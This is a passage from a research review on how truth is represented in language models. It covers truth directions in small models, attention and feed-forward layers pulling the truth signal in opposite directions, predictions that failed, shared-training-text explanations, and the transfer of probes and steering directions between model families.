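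Another result makes at least as much sense if the directions reflect answers rather than truth. When Vicidomini removed the full stop, so that the last token was the answer itself, the overall truth direction changed considerably (cosine 0.474), but the arrangement of the relations stayed similar (correlation 0.775). A useful control would use pairs of false answers to the same questions. If their directions had the same arrangement, truth would not be needed to explain it.

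### Attention and feed-forward layers

Vicidomini also compared the attention and feed-forward outputs within each block. In the block where truth was most readable, it was easier to read from the attention output than from the feed-forward output in all fourteen models. The gap in AUC ranged from 0.006 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to 0.137 for Granite-3b. The experiment's design favours attention, because only attention can bring information about the answer to the final full stop.

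The feed-forward layers' opposition to the truth signal is less expected. Vicidomini fitted a truth direction just before a block's feed-forward layer and measured how far each component moved true and false statements apart along it. Near the block of Llama-3.2-3B where truth was most readable, attention shifted true statements 1.63 standard deviations toward the true side relative to false ones, while the feed-forward layer shifted them 1.43 toward the false side. In an earlier analysis, feed-forward layers had seemed to support the truth signal first and oppose it one block later, but this was partly an artefact of fitting the direction to activations that already included the layer's own output.

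Setting the feed-forward outputs to zero for three blocks after the peak made truth more readable in all nine models tested. In Llama-3.2-1B, the AUC rose from 0.551 to 0.744. But when Vicidomini removed only the part of the output along the truth direction, the AUC rose by just 0.014 on average, so output that directly opposes the truth direction explains little of the loss. In three models, removing the rest of the output from the first block after the peak made truth less readable in later blocks, which seem to use some of what these layers add.

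The study doesn't identify the neurons responsible. However, Ahmad and colleagues found individual components that opposed a model's verdict in proportion to the signal they received, which could be a related effect.

### Predictions that failed

Vicidomini wrote down several predictions before running the experiments, and some failed. One failed prediction was that the shared arrangement would come from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The Llama-3.2 and Gemma 2 models tested were trained this way, but TinyLlama and OLMo-2-1B were not. Those two ranked fifth and seventh of the fourteen models for average agreement, above both Llama-3.2 models and both Gemma models.

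Two predictions about architecture also failed. Vicidomini expected Phi-2 not to show the opposition between attention and feed-forward layers, because it runs the two in parallel, but it did. Vicidomini also expected the opposition in the two Granite models, which send each token to only some of their feed-forward networks, but they did not show it consistently. Across four models, the strength of the opposition appeared to be linked to model size, but the link disappeared when Vicidomini measured ten.

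Instruction tuning also had uneven effects. The tuned and base versions of Qwen2.5-3B agreed almost perfectly, at 0.983, while those of Gemma-2-2b agreed at 0.882. The tuned Gemma had the lowest average agreement with the other models, and Vicidomini does not explain why.

The evidence comes only from a single dataset and models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The models correctly completed only 26% to 42% of a sample of the facts, so many of the statements may concern facts they haven't learned.

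### Could shared training text explain the truth results?

The distillation result makes a common teacher an unlikely explanation, but common training text is still a possible one. TinyLlama and OLMo-2-1B were trained on different collections, SlimPajama and Dolma, both of which consist largely of web pages. In any large collection of web pages, Paris will appear near France more often than near Italy.

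A simpler version of this explanation is that probes only pick up the wording of the test statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training classifiers on the text of several truth datasets, without a language model's activations or any knowledge of the world. On most of the datasets, the classifiers did little better than chance. They also transferred badly to new wording, and one trained on affirmative statements about cities was right on only 35% of the negated ones. Surface wording is therefore unlikely to explain most successful truth probes on these datasets. But this control can't measure how much of the probes' success comes from words that often occur together, because the classifiers weren't trained on the wider text in which they do.

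A stronger test would adapt Fu and colleagues' experiment on numbers to facts. Researchers could train models on text in which country names had been swapped between documents, so that each name stayed as common as before but no longer matched the facts. An easier control would be to calculate Vicidomini's 528 cosines from static word vectors such as GloVe, using the difference between the true and false answers in each pair. Those vectors record which words occur together but do not represent whole sentences. If they produced the same arrangement, shared text would be enough to explain the agreement between models.

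### Carrying a direction into another model

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tests whether a truth direction from one model works in another. Sadeghi and Becker used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, with truth labels from TruthfulQA and, for comparison, sentiment labels from positive and negative reviews. They ran each pair of models on the same neutral text and fitted a linear map from each model's activations to the other's, without using the truth or sentiment labels.

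A steering direction and a probe need different conversions. Suppose that B represents the same property as A but with values twice as large. A step of 1 in A then corresponds to a step of 2 in B, but a probe that multiplies A's value by 1 must multiply B's by 0.5 to give the same score. For a steering direction δ and a probe w, the general rules are

δ_B = M_(A→B) δ_A

w_B = M_(B→A)ᵀ w_A

The second rule translates B's activation into A's space and then applies A's probe, so it uses the reverse map. If the models differed only by a rotation, both rules would convert a direction in the same way. The map between real models also stretches some directions more than others, so a probe and a steering direction that point the same way in A may not do so in B.

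The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe had an AUC of 0.90, a transferred probe that kept 85% would have an AUC of 0.84. Since the map was fitted without labelled statements, a probe could transfer only if both models also represented the relevant information in corresponding ways on neutral text.

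Steering tended to transfer less well than probing. Sadeghi and Becker compared transferred mean differences with the target model's own, choosing the strength of each so that both changed predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 11 of 12 cases, steering kept a smaller share of its effect than probing kept of its performance. The evidence for this tendency is not firm, because 9 of the 12 cases were inconclusive by criteria the researchers set beforehand.

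This is the most direct evidence that truth-related information corresponds across families, and it comes from larger models than Vicidomini's. But true answers in TruthfulQA are more likely than false ones to begin with a negation. A probe that partly detected negation would also transfer, because the neutral text used to fit the map contains many negations. Repeating the test with probes trained on statements about cities, and including negated statements, would help separate the two explanations.

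A successful transfer still doesn't pair up individual neurons, since the map can combine every coordinate in one model to predict each coordinate in the other. Components are easier to match between a model and its descendants, which keep its layout and start from its weights. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scores attention heads for truthfulness in a base model, such as LLaMA2-7B, and applies the same scores to fine-tuned versions, such as Vicuna-7B. Head 5 in a given layer of Vicuna-7B started as head 5 in the same layer of LLaMA2-7B, but neither has a special connection with head 5 in a Qwen model.

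Sparse autoencoder features might offer a level of comparison between whole directions and single neurons, but none of these studies matched truth or number features across model families. Vicidomini leaves comparing truth directions with autoencoder features to future work. For numbers, the Llama and Gemma features that peak at particular character counts would be a good place to start. Researchers could run both models on the same wrapped text and check whether features with the same peak respond to the same lines, including lines wrapped at widths other than 150 characters.
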